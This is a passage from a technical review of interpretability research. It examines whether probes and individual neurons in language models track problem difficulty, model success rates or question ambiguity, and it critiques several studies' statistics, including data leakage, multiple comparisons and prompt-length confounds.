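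Part of that decline comes from the labels, because a stronger model solves many problems every time, and a ranking can't separate problems with identical success rates. Suppose a share $t$ of the problems have a perfect record and the rest all differ. Even a predictor that puts every problem in the right order, without ties, then has a Spearman correlation of at most

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - t^3}.$$

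The limit is 0.94 if half of the problems have a success rate of 1, but only 0.70 if four fifths do. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report this share, but they do report that a majority vote over five answers was right on 60% of AMC problems at low effort and 84% at high effort, so more of the success rates must be close to 1 at high effort.

AUROC for predicting whether the majority vote fails doesn't have this limit, and on AMC it also falls, from 0.79 to 0.69. The hidden state therefore seems to become less informative about success as the model reasons longer.

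Lugoloobi and colleagues also report a drop in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about four fifths of the drop comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. At high effort, the majority vote failed on just two of them, and an AUROC based on two failures is very imprecise. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, AUROC stayed at about 0.85 at all three effort levels.

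These results set a standard for neuron-level claims. On AMC, a neuron probe for human difficulty should score close to 0.83–0.87, and one for the success rate should score close to the value in the table's right-hand column for the same model and settings. On MATH, a neuron probe should predict majority-vote failures with an AUROC of about 0.85. Comparisons should use the same training and test problems, because scores depend heavily on the dataset.

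### Problems that look hard and still get solved

A probe on the prompt reads activations before the model writes any reasoning, but whether the model succeeds depends partly on how much reasoning follows. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model, the same prompts with different limits on the number of tokens it could write. Among 42 MATH problems that it didn't solve almost immediately, it solved 0% from scratch with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 79% with a limit of 8,192.

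The prompt was identical under both token limits, and so was every activation at its last token. Any probe at that position would have given the same scores whether the model solved none of the problems or most of them. A probe can learn to predict success under one limit, but it may be badly wrong under another. More tokens don't always help, however, and Gemma-4 E4B, another small model, stayed at 10–12% on its own set of such problems whatever the limit.

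In terms of item response theory, longer reasoning raises the solver's ability but does not change the problem's difficulty. If two problems have difficulties of 0 and 2, a solver with an ability of 1 solves them 73% and 27% of the time, and one with an ability of 5 solves them 99% and 95% of the time. A probe that ranks the second problem as harder is still right at the higher ability, even though the model now usually solves it.

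The example also shows that human and model difficulty can appear to diverge even when they rank the problems in the same order. With five samples per problem, the stronger solver gets all five right 97% of the time on the first problem and 78% of the time on the second, so the two problems will usually look equally easy. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the correlation between their success probe's predictions and the students' difficulty scores fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as GPT-OSS-20B's effort increased. Bunched success rates could account for some of that drop.

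A second comparison is more convincing because both predictors were tested on the same outcomes, so bunching can't explain the difference between them. At every effort level, the success probe was better than the students' difficulty scores at predicting which majority votes would fail. Some problems are harder for the model than for students, and others are easier.

Reasoning length may also help to explain why problems that look hard get solved. GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that students find hard, and this tendency is stronger at higher effort. If the extra tokens help, writing more on the problems that look hardest weakens the link between looking hard and failing. The data don't show that the hidden-state signal causes the longer reasoning, and one steering experiment found no such effect.

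That experiment is from *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), which also compared difficulty probes on four models. The probes ranked problems very similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.926 for every pair. They should have disagreed more if they mostly detected each model's particular weaknesses rather than a property of the problem.

### What training does to the signal

Lugoloobi and Russell tracked both kinds of difficulty during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems of level 3 or above, using a version of the GRPO algorithm. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% after 43 steps. They saved the model at each step and fitted new probes to each version.

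The AMC probes, which used human labels, stayed stable or improved, particularly in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes, which used model-derived labels, got worse in early and middle layers, by up to 50% in places. After removing the overall trend across training steps from both probe performance and MATH-500 accuracy, Lugoloobi and Russell found that a stronger AMC probe was associated with higher accuracy, and a stronger GSM8K probe with slightly lower accuracy. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies a stable human-difficulty signal and overwrites a noisy model-derived one.

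There is a simpler explanation for the opposite trends. The training problems were competition mathematics, which is much closer to AMC than to GSM8K. Training may have sharpened the model's representation of competition problems but not of easy word problems, regardless of who supplied the labels. Telling the two explanations apart would require following both kinds of label on the same problems, as in the later AMC study. The probe results also come from a single training run. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the reported significance levels (p < 0.001 for AMC and p = 0.022 for GSM8K) overstate the amount of independent evidence.

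Lugoloobi and colleagues compared four finished models from the Qwen2.5-7B family on MATH, using a separate probe to predict each model's own success. The AUROC was 0.77 for the base model, 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version, 0.85 for the mathematics version and 0.74 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. The four models fail on different problems, so each probe had a different target. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether long-reasoning training changed the hidden state or just made failures harder to predict.

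*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) used the same difficulty scores for every model, fitted to the results of 32 models. It compared six reasoning models with matched models that had only ordinary instruction tuning. On programming problems, the two groups' hidden states changed differently with difficulty while the models were writing, but probes at the last prompt token didn't show a matching difference. Reasoning training seems to change the hidden states during writing more clearly than it changes how readable difficulty is beforehand.

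*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also relied mainly on human labels, using DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with human difficulty ratings. Its probe revealed attention heads with difficulty-related patterns, which were clearer in some models than in others and could change during training.

### Estimating success without sampling at test time

The success-rate probes above learn one number per problem. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, use every step of the sampled answers instead. They treat the writing of an answer as a chain of states, where each state consists of the hidden states so far and the latest token. The model receives a reward at the end that depends on the quality of its answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the reward the model can expect from there,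 and for any state before the end

$$V(s_t) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, the value of the starting state is simply the chance that the model will answer correctly. With a smaller $\gamma$, long answers lose value as well. A discount of 0.999 would reduce the starting value of a certainly correct 500-token answer to 0.61, so the estimate would mix failure with reasoning length.

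Zhu and colleagues train a small two-layer network to estimate these values from the last layer's hidden state. They generate answers to a set of training questions. At each token of an answer, they adjust the network so that its estimate moves closer to its discounted estimate at the next token, or to the actual reward if the token is the last. This spreads information about the final result back towards the beginning of the answer. For a new question, they run the prompt through the model, compute the value of the first state without generating an answer, and call the question hard if the value falls below a threshold.

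They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which accept both images and text. A question counted as easy if the model answered it correctly all three times. The AUROC was above 0.9 on two general image benchmarks, MMBench and ScienceQA, and about 0.86 on MathVista, which combines mathematics with images. It was 0.81–0.83 on commonsense questions, 0.71–0.73 on StrategyQA, whose questions need several implicit steps, and 0.67–0.68 on GSM8K. Asking the models directly how hard a question was usually gave scores near chance.

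The easy and hard labels are rather unstable. A question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time has only a 51% chance of three correct answers in a row, so its label is close to a coin toss. Zhu and colleagues tried up to six attempts on MMBench and found little change in their overall classification score, but borderline questions may be more common in other datasets.

Zhu and colleagues don't compare their network with a linear probe trained on the same success labels, so it's unclear what the step-by-step training adds. On GSM8K, Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probes reached 0.72–0.78 for two Qwen mathematics models. The models and labels differ, but nothing here suggests that the more elaborate method works better on mathematics.

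The estimator also has to be trained separately for each model. One that Zhu and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.47–0.50 on Llama-3.1-8B, no better than chance. Models with similar signals can store them along unrelated directions. Likewise, the index of a difficulty-sensitive neuron in Qwen should not help locate one in Llama.

### From trivia to mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked whether one direction in the hidden state predicts success on many kinds of question. They took the hidden state at the question's last token and let the model answer once, always choosing the most probable next token. Then they averaged the hidden states separately for correctly and incorrectly answered questions, which gave two means, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The direction is the difference between them, and the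 score for a new question with hidden state $h$ is its position along that direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

with $\mu$ halfway between the means. This is the same kind of comparison that Yoon and colleagues make one neuron at a time, applied to a whole vector and with the model's own success as the label.

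They learned the direction from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The AUROC on other TriviaQA questions was 0.73–0.83. Without retraining, the same direction reached 0.73–0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, 0.68–0.83 on famous people's birth years and 0.78–0.86 on simple sums. It was less reliable for Olympic medal winners (0.59–0.77) and close to chance on GSM8K (0.50–0.60).

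Some models said they didn't know the answer to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for a specific answer. Their scores on those questions were lower than on questions they attempted and got wrong. The direction therefore seems to track something like confidence about facts. That would explain the poor result on GSM8K, where the model has to get through several steps without a mistake rather than recall an obscure fact.

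Success on word problems can still be read from the hidden state, even though the TriviaQA direction fails to transfer to them. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on GSM8K, accuracy was 65–67%, compared with about 50% for the TriviaQA direction. Lugoloobi and colleagues found reasonable transfer within mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a success probe trained on MATH scored 0.72 on GSM8K, compared with 0.77 for one trained on GSM8K. Transfer fails mainly between recalling facts and working through a problem.

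Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' prompts may exaggerate that break, because they probably led the models to answer without writing out the steps. None of the six models solved more than 44.3% of GSM8K, whereas the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 69% in Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests. If the models did skip the steps, the GSM8K labels describe which problems they can solve that way, and a model that writes out its reasoning may fail on different ones.

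### How much remains once the question's difficulty is known

A probe can predict success by detecting either the question's difficulty or something about how the current attempt is going. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to separate the two in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that sends each token through the same 48 layers four times instead of once. The main task was a set of artificial logic puzzles, each with a few facts, a few rules and a statement to classify as true, false or unknown.

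Kirin's probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in attempts that had not yet stated an answer. On the first set of puzzles, it predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the final answer would be correct. The probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens gave an AUROC of 0.515, so the hidden states seemed to add a great deal of information.

Most of the advantage disappeared in a second test with 1,164 new puzzles. This time the baseline also included six facts about each question: its length, the depth of the proof it required, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The baseline alone scored 0.681, the hidden states alone 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Adding the hidden states to the baseline therefore raised the score by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The test set contained only 59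 incorrect answers, so the result is consistent with either a modest contribution from the hidden states or none.

The result more relevant to difficulty-sensitive neurons concerns the hidden state at the last prompt token, before any reasoning. Adding this hidden state to the question features raised the AUROC by 0.026 (interval −0.010 to 0.058), and by 0.012 on 2,000 GSM8K problems (interval −0.093 to 0.122). This hidden state adds little that these tests could detect once the question's difficulty is known.

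Such a probe can still be useful. When deciding how much computation to use on an ordinary maths problem, nobody knows its proof depth, let alone its correct answer, and a probe can stand in for that information.

After the first tokens of reasoning, the hidden states contain information besides difficulty. Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A prompt-only probe can't distinguish them because it gives every attempt at a question the same score.

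Bulut makes the same point about published AUROCs. If a dataset contains one attempt per problem, every comparison is between two different problems, so a score that reflects only difficulty can achieve a high AUROC. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, such a score reached 0.873. A high AUROC from prompt activations is therefore good evidence that a probe can rank problems, but no evidence that it can predict the outcome of a particular attempt.

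### What a neuron selected on MATH levels should track

Yoon and colleagues select their neurons with MATH levels, which are human grades of difficulty, but they use the neurons to decide how many answers a model needs, which depends on how difficult the problem is for the model. These two kinds of difficulty can differ considerably. On 500 MATH problems, the difficulty scores that Gjølbye and colleagues fitted to 32 models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.42 with the levels. The coarseness of the five-point scale explains little of this gap, because with equal numbers of problems at each level, ties would lower the highest possible correlation only to about 0.98.

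If a set of neurons ranks problems by MATH level with a correlation of 0.85, and is related to model difficulty only through level, its expected correlation with the 32-model difficulty is about 0.85 × 0.42, or 0.36. The correlation could be higher if the neurons also respond to whatever makes problems hard specifically for models, but there is no reason to expect that from neurons selected by level.

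These neurons most likely track human difficulty. They should respond to AMC problems that students find hard, and probably to problems on which the model writes more. They should also predict the model's failures to some extent, mostly in weaker models that answer briefly, because those models fail on many of the problems that people fail on. As reasoning effort increases, the neurons' activations should still track human difficulty but predict failure less well.

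Yoon and colleagues' validation plots can't test this prediction, because the AIME problems that their probe rates hardest are harder than most MATH problems for both people and the models in the study. A better test would use problems that are hard for people but easy for the model, and the reverse, such as level 5 problems that the model always solves and level 2 problems that it usually fails. The neurons will rank the first group as harder if they follow human difficulty, and the second if they follow the model's own difficulty.

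## Is the difficulty signal in a few neurons or spread over many?

A hidden state consists of several thousand numbers, and a probe that predicts difficulty from it might rely on a few of them or on nearly all. The evidence so far suggests that the signal is spread out. One study reported that 50 coordinates predicted difficulty better than the full layer that contained them, but that finding was later withdrawn. In another study, probes needed about twenty directions per layer to approach their full accuracy. Neither study examined the hidden units of feed-forward layers individually, so nobody has directly tested whether a few of them carry most of the signal.

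### Two kinds of planning difficulty

Huang and colleagues reported the finding that didn't last. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of eight tasks, each with 130 planning problems about small simulated worlds, such as a delivery network with trucks and planes. Some tasks concern a single step, such as listing the actions possible now, while others concern everything that could ever happen, such as naming an action that will never become possible.

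They gave the problems to models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and keeping notes in files. They then fitted item response models to the results. The version that best balanced accuracy and simplicity gives each problem $j$ two difficulties and each solver $i$ two abilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2}).$$

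Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A solver with an ability of 3 on both dimensions has about a 91% chance of solving a problem with a difficulty of 0 on both. If the second difficulty rises to 3.6, the chance falls to 34%, and doubling the first ability to 6 then raises it only to 35%.

Huang and colleagues call the first dimension operational reasoning, because the single-step tasks are difficult along it, and they call the second structural enumeration. Larger models were much better at the first but hardly any better at the second.

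### A small set that stopped winning

To see whether the two difficulties have their own neurons, Huang and colleagues ran their correlation test on the 5,120 output coordinates of one layer of Qwen3.5 27B. They matched each coordinate that passed the test with the difficulty it correlated with more strongly. In the revised version of the paper, 2,643 coordinates are selective for operational difficulty and 2,317 for structural difficulty, together 97% of the layer.

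They then fitted linear probes to the 50 most selective coordinates for each difficulty and compared them with probes on the full layer. They trained each probe on seven tasks and tested it on the eighth, leaving each task out once. The original and revised versions of the paper give opposite results. The table shows mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Version and target | 50 coordinates | Full layer |
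|---|---|---|
| Original, operational | 0.79 | 1.98 |
| Original, structural | 2.53 | 3.65 |
| Revised, operational | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Revised, structural | 4.75 | 4.18 |

The original version concluded that difficulty is concentrated in a few coordinates. It also cited the lack of overlap between the two sets of 50 as evidence that the difficulties occupy separate parts of the layer. The revised version drops the first conclusion and points out that the sets could not have overlapped, because the assignment rule never puts a coordinate in both.

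The most likely cause is how the 50 coordinates were chosen. The revised analysis chooses them again in each training fold, using only the seven training tasks. No such step is documented for the original analysis. If it chose the coordinates once, using all eight tasks, then each test task influenced which coordinates the probe used. *Molecular signatures from omics data*, an article on predicting disease from molecular measurements, warns that this mistake can produce perfect test scores even when the labels are random.

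The mistake would be especially damaging here because there are so few independent data points. Each difficulty score is a baseline shared by the whole task plus an adjustment for the individual problem, so predicting difficulty on a new task depends mostly on getting its baseline right, and there are only eight baselines to learn from, rather than 1,040 data points. Among 5,120 independent coordinates with no relation to difficulty, we would expect the best to correlate with the eight baselines at about 0.96 by chance, and the fiftieth best at about 0.84. Selecting coordinates using all eight tasks therefore favours those whose average on the test task already happens to fit its baseline.

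Leakage can't explain all the differences, though. The full-layer errors also changed, from 1.98 to 1.25 and from 3.65 to 4.18, and a full-layer probe involves no choice of coordinates. Between the two versions, Huang and colleagues added models, refitted the difficulty scores and switched from layer 64 to layer 52. Nobody has published results for the original data with the selection done properly, which would settle how much of the change came from leakage.

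The revised errors are also large. The task averages reported by Huang and colleagues imply that always guessing the mean of the seven training tasks, without using the activations, would give an error of at least 1.7 for operational difficulty and at least 4.6 for structural difficulty. The full layer predicts both better than this baseline. The 50 coordinates predict operational difficulty better than the baseline, but are little better, if at all, on structural difficulty. Because both predictors are weak, comparing them gives better evidence about whether the original claim holds up than about where difficulty is stored.

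The 97% may also reflect differences between the eight tasks rather than difficulty. Each task has its own question wording and answer format, so activations will differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The significance test treats all 1,040 problems as independent, so a correlation of only 0.06 counts as significant. If a coordinate and both difficulty scores varied only between tasks, a coordinate unrelated to difficulty would still reach 0.06 with at least one of the scores about 99% of the time. We should therefore expect nearly every coordinate to test as selective even if the layer merely distinguishes the tasks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no test that accounts for this clustering by task, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

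A signal in 50 output coordinates could come from thousands of hidden units, so the original result would not have identified 50 neurons in the strict sense even if it had held up.

### The best of 348,160 neurons

A search through all of a model's hidden neurons has many independent problems to work with, but far more neurons to test. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 348,160 neurons. If none of them were related to difficulty, their correlations with difficulty across 500 graded problems would still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045.

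The largest correlation depends on how far into the tails 348,160 draws can be expected to reach. A normally distributed quantity goes beyond 4.68 standard deviations, in one direction or the other, about once in that many draws, so

$$|r|_{\max} \approx \frac{4.68}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.21 .$$

If the best neuron in a search of the whole model with 500 problems had a correlation of 0.2, it would be indistinguishable from noise. A Bonferroni correction would require a correlation of about 0.23. Real neurons are correlated with each other, which reduces the effective number of candidates, but even with only 10,000 independent candidates, the best would reach 0.17 by chance. Using more problems helps much more, since with 5,000 the best unrelated neuron would reach only about 0.07.

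Chance correlations look much more impressive in combination. Suppose that $k$ neurons each have a correlation of $r$ with difficulty and are otherwise independent. If we put them on the same scale, flip signs where necessary and take the average, its correlation with difficulty is

$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,r^2}} .$$

The 50 best unrelated neurons in the example would have an average correlation of about 0.18 with difficulty. Combined, they would reach a correlation of 0.79 on the 500 problems used to find them, which is close to the scores of real difficulty probes, but about zero on new problems. Splitting the data after choosing the neurons would not reveal this, because the neurons fit the test half by luck just as well as the training half.

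A probe can also beat chance on held-out data when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. But a probe on the same untrained network also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, because random weights still preserve some information about the words.

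The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and see how much of the result remains. This check would be easy to run on difficulty-sensitive neurons. If the search found equally good ones in an untrained network, the neurons it found in the trained model could hardly be evidence of something the model learned.

### Twenty directions per layer

Another way to measure concentration is to count the directions a probe needs. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues built difficulty probes for a competition on predicting whether a model's correct answer would survive a rewording of the problem or an added contradiction. Very few examples had labels for that, so they trained the probes to predict difficulty instead, which they defined as reasoning length.

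Qwen3.5-4B answered each of 497 olympiad and contest problems twice. Its reasoning length on a problem was measured as the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, averaged over the two answers and capped at 32,768 tokens. For 194 of the problems at least one answer hit the cap, so the measure can't separate the hardest problems very well. Each prompt was then run through four small reasoning models, and a separate linear probe was fitted at every layer of each model to predict Qwen's reasoning length from the hidden states, averaged over all the prompt's tokens. Each model's final score is the mean of its layers' predictions. On held-out problems, these scores reached Spearman correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 with Qwen's reasoning length.

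Ishraq and colleagues refitted the probes on principal components to see how concentrated the signal was. The first principal component of a set of hidden states is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

| Components kept per layer | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
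| 20 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| All | 0.77–0.79 |

A single component gives a little over half the full correlation, and using more than twenty adds little. Difficulty is evidently not the main way the hidden states of these prompts differ. Ishraq and colleagues conclude from this exploratory analysis that the probe uses a subspace of 20 to 50 dimensions.

The table can be read in more than one way. Principal components are ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them, regardless of difficulty. A linear probe on twenty of them still computes one weighted sum, which is a single direction in the original space. So the model might have one clean difficulty direction that lies at an angle to the components, or it might have twenty partial clues, such as the topic or the kind of answer required, that only the regression combines. Surface features account for about half of the variation in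 the probe's score, which fits partial clues better. A direct test would be to delete the probe's direction from the hidden states and train a new probe on what remains. If the model has one clean direction, the new probe should fail.

The components don't show how many neurons are involved either, since each one mixes all the coordinates. They do make it less likely that a neuron tracked difficulty closely but varied little. Such a neuron would be almost invisible in the first twenty components, so adding the rest should have produced a clear gain, but the gain was only about 0.03.

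Across layers, however, the signal is repeated. One layer between half and three quarters of the way through the model scored 0.78 alone, as high as the average over all layers, and one in the first tenth already scored 0.69. Any search that ranks neurons from the whole network will therefore tend to find many copies of the same information.

### Eight attention heads in the last layer

The most specific claim about the signal's location concerns attention heads, not feed-forward neurons. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues traced difficulty to particular heads in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each layer of this model has 28 attention heads, which independently gather information from earlier tokens and each add a vector to the hidden state.

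They began with a linear probe for human difficulty ratings, trained on the final layer's representation of the last prompt token. To score head $i$, they set the output of every other head in the layer to zero, passed the remaining output $z_i$ through the layer's output matrix, and measured how far the result pointed along the probe's direction $v$. The head's sensitivity is the difference between hard and easy problems:

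$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}\!\left[\frac{z_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} \,\Big|\, \text{hard}\right] - \text{mean}\!\left[\frac{z_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} \,\Big|\, \text{easy}\right].$$

On hard problems, heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 (the "hard" heads) raised the probe's reading, and heads 10 to 13 (the "easy" heads) lowered it. To confirm that the signal was in these heads, Lee and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the easy heads by 0.1 and those of the hard heads by 2. On problems rated 3.0, the probe's average estimate rose from 2.7 to 3.8. Reversing the multipliers lowered it to 1.6. On problems rated 9.0, the estimate rose from 9.6 to 10.2 with the original multipliers and fell to 7.1 with the reversed ones.

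This experiment is close to circular. The heads were chosen because their outputs move the probe's reading, and the experiment shows that changing those outputs moves the reading. Suppose that on easy problems the "hard" heads add 0.6 to the estimate and the "easy" heads subtract 0.6. Doubling the "hard" heads' outputs adds another 0.6, and shrinking the "easy" heads' outputs to a tenth removes 0.54 of the subtraction. The total rise of 1.14 is almost exactly the shift at level 3, and the calculation assumes nothing about what the model does with the information.

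The results are less favourable on a better test, which measures something the heads were not selected to influence. With the heads set to make problems "look harder", the model wrote 3% to 15% fewer tokens on problems rated 3.0 to 5.0, although harder problems normally get longer answers. The revised version of the paper adds control heads and a probe trained independently of the selection. On Qwen, random heads shifted that probe's output more than the selected heads did. The selected heads changed answer length relative to the controls, but the direction varied between models.

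Other models don't show the same arrangement. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, heads 10 to 13 reversed their response to difficulty. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only one head stood out. Yet the probe's estimates correlated with human ratings almost as strongly for Llama (0.82) as for Qwen (0.85). A model evidently doesn't need a recognisable group of heads in its last layer to have a readable difficulty signal.

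None of this competes with a feed-forward account, because the two kinds of component write to the same place. Apart from a final rescaling, the hidden state that the probe reads is a sum, so the reading can be split up accordingly:

$$v \cdot h = v \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} v \cdot z + \sum_{\text{feed-forward layers}} v \cdot \text{FFN},$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. Lee and colleagues looked at the attention terms and left the feed-forward terms unmeasured. Nor does a large term in the last layer mean that difficulty is worked out there. Feed-forward neurons in earlier layers may have produced the information that a head passes on.

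They found that heads in early layers responded less, but they measured this with a direction learned at the end of the network, and earlier layers may represent difficulty along a different one. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports two distinct representations of difficulty in Llama and Qwen models, one in shallow layers and one in deep layers. Given this result and the score of 0.69 from the first tenth of the network, the signal is unlikely to originate in the final layer.

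### Many weak neurons or one strong one

The finding that thousands of neurons respond slightly to difficulty is closer to evidence against localisation than to strong support for difficulty-sensitive neurons. Suppose that each of a layer's 5,120 neurons has a correlation of 0.1 with difficulty, which accounts for 1% of its variation, and that they are otherwise independent. By the formula for combined neurons, any 50 of them together would reach a correlation of 0.58, and any 1,000 would reach 0.95. Now suppose instead that one neuron has a correlation of 0.95 and the rest have none. A probe on the full layer could score about as well as in the first case, but a random set of 50 neurons would have only a 1% chance of including that one.

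Both layers would have an excellent probe score, but only the second would have a difficulty neuron. We can tell them apart by measuring how quickly the score rises as neurons are added, and by comparing a chosen set of neurons with a random set of the same size.

Weak responses across many neurons are often attributed to superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder of a stated type can still recover each one to a stated accuracy. Overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. The best spacing for three features in a two-dimensional space is 120 degrees apart, and a reading along one feature's direction then also includes −0.5 times the value of each of the others. If the features are difficulty, prompt length and topic, an input with values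 of 1, 1 and 0 gives a difficulty reading of 0.5 instead of 1. This error, called interference, matters less when features are rarely active together, because a nonlinear decoder can then suppress most of it.

But Shi and colleagues point out that neurons responding to several features don't prove superposition. If two features have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds equally strongly to both features, even though the directions don't overlap and a probe can recover both features perfectly. Similarly, if difficulty has its own direction that isn't aligned with the neurons' axes, every neuron will respond to it a little.

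Some of the weak responses may not involve a difficulty feature. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) found that the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B becomes sparser as problems get harder, meaning that more of its total activity sits in fewer coordinates. Three measures of sparsity each had a correlation stronger than 0.89 with the difficulty levels of MATH-500. A general change like this would alter the typical size of many activations. A search for neurons whose activation size differs between easy and hard problems would find them throughout the network, and none would have a special connection to difficulty.

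Individual neurons can still have specific roles. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines how a model chooses between "have" and "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and finds feed-forward neurons suited to this task, including one that responds to singular nouns and pronouns. Unlike grammatical number, which has two values and immediately affects the next word, difficulty varies by degree and summarises many properties of a problem, each of which could have its own neurons.

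Research on other properties suggests that real networks fall somewhere between the two imaginary layers. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that about ten selected neurons can work well, but that random sets also carry a good part of the signal, and that selection helps most when the sets are smallest. For hallucination, Derogar Odolou and colleagues also found that selection helped most clearly in very small sets, though not in every model. The neurons chosen may also vary with the data used to select them. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the 20 top-ranked neurons from different parts of the training data had only four in common.

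## Can a handful of neurons carry a related property?

Nobody has shown that a few feed-forward neurons are enough to predict difficulty, but researchers have reported small sets that detect related properties, such as whether a question is ambiguous or an answer is made up. Other units can usually detect the same property, and the ambiguity neurons may largely be detecting prompt length. The best-understood example is a group of neurons that adjust a model's confidence in its next token, because researchers have traced how those neurons affect the output.

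### One coordinate for ambiguity

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme result, a single neuron that detects ambiguous questions about 90% of the time. They used two datasets that pair an ambiguous question with a clear one. In AmbigQA, people rewrote a vague question to fit one of its possible meanings, for example by adding "NBA" to a question about an All-Star game. In SituatedQA, the clear version adds a missing time or place.

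Their units are hidden-state coordinates, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. They averaged the hidden state at layer 14 over all the prompt's tokens and trained a linear probe on 400 questions of each kind. They then ranked the coordinates by the size of the probe's weights and added random noise to the top ones to measure how much accuracy the probe lost. They identified one coordinate in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B this way. New probes that used only those coordinates did nearly as well as probes on the whole hidden state. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test questions of each kind.

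| Model | Coordinates | AmbigQA, selected | AmbigQA, all | SituatedQA, selected | SituatedQA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 90.3% | 93.3% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 88.6% | 90.7% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

Four other methods scored only 47–62%. Three of them prompt the model to judge the question or ask for clarification. The selected coordinates were the same for both datasets, and a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other.

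### The coordinate may be counting tokens

Mistral's ambiguity coordinate is number 2070. A year earlier, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had identified the same coordinate of Mistral 7B as one that holds massive activations, which appear on only a few tokens and can be thousands of times larger than typical values. In Mistral, they first appear in layer 2 and last through most of the network.

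Which tokens have them depends on the prompt. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that when a prompt begins with the special start-of-text token, as it normally does, Mistral puts a massive activation on that token. The start token can't attend to anything after it, so its hidden state is identical for every question. If its value at coordinate 2070 is $M$ and the prompt has $T$ tokens, the average over the prompt is

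$$\bar{h}_{2070} = \frac{M + \text{(the other tokens' values)}}{T} \approx \frac{M}{T},$$

provided that the other tokens' values are small. With an invented $M$ of 300, a ten-token prompt has an average of about 30 and a twelve-token prompt about 25. The coordinate would then measure prompt length very precisely, and in both datasets the clear question is usually the ambiguous one with words added.

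Several of Zhang and colleagues' other findings fit this explanation. Probe accuracy levels off before layer 5, soon after massive activations appear. The probe transfers between the datasets, both of which clarify questions by adding detail. It also labels 89–98% of TriviaQA questions as clear, and TriviaQA questions tend to be longer than the search queries behind AmbigQA.

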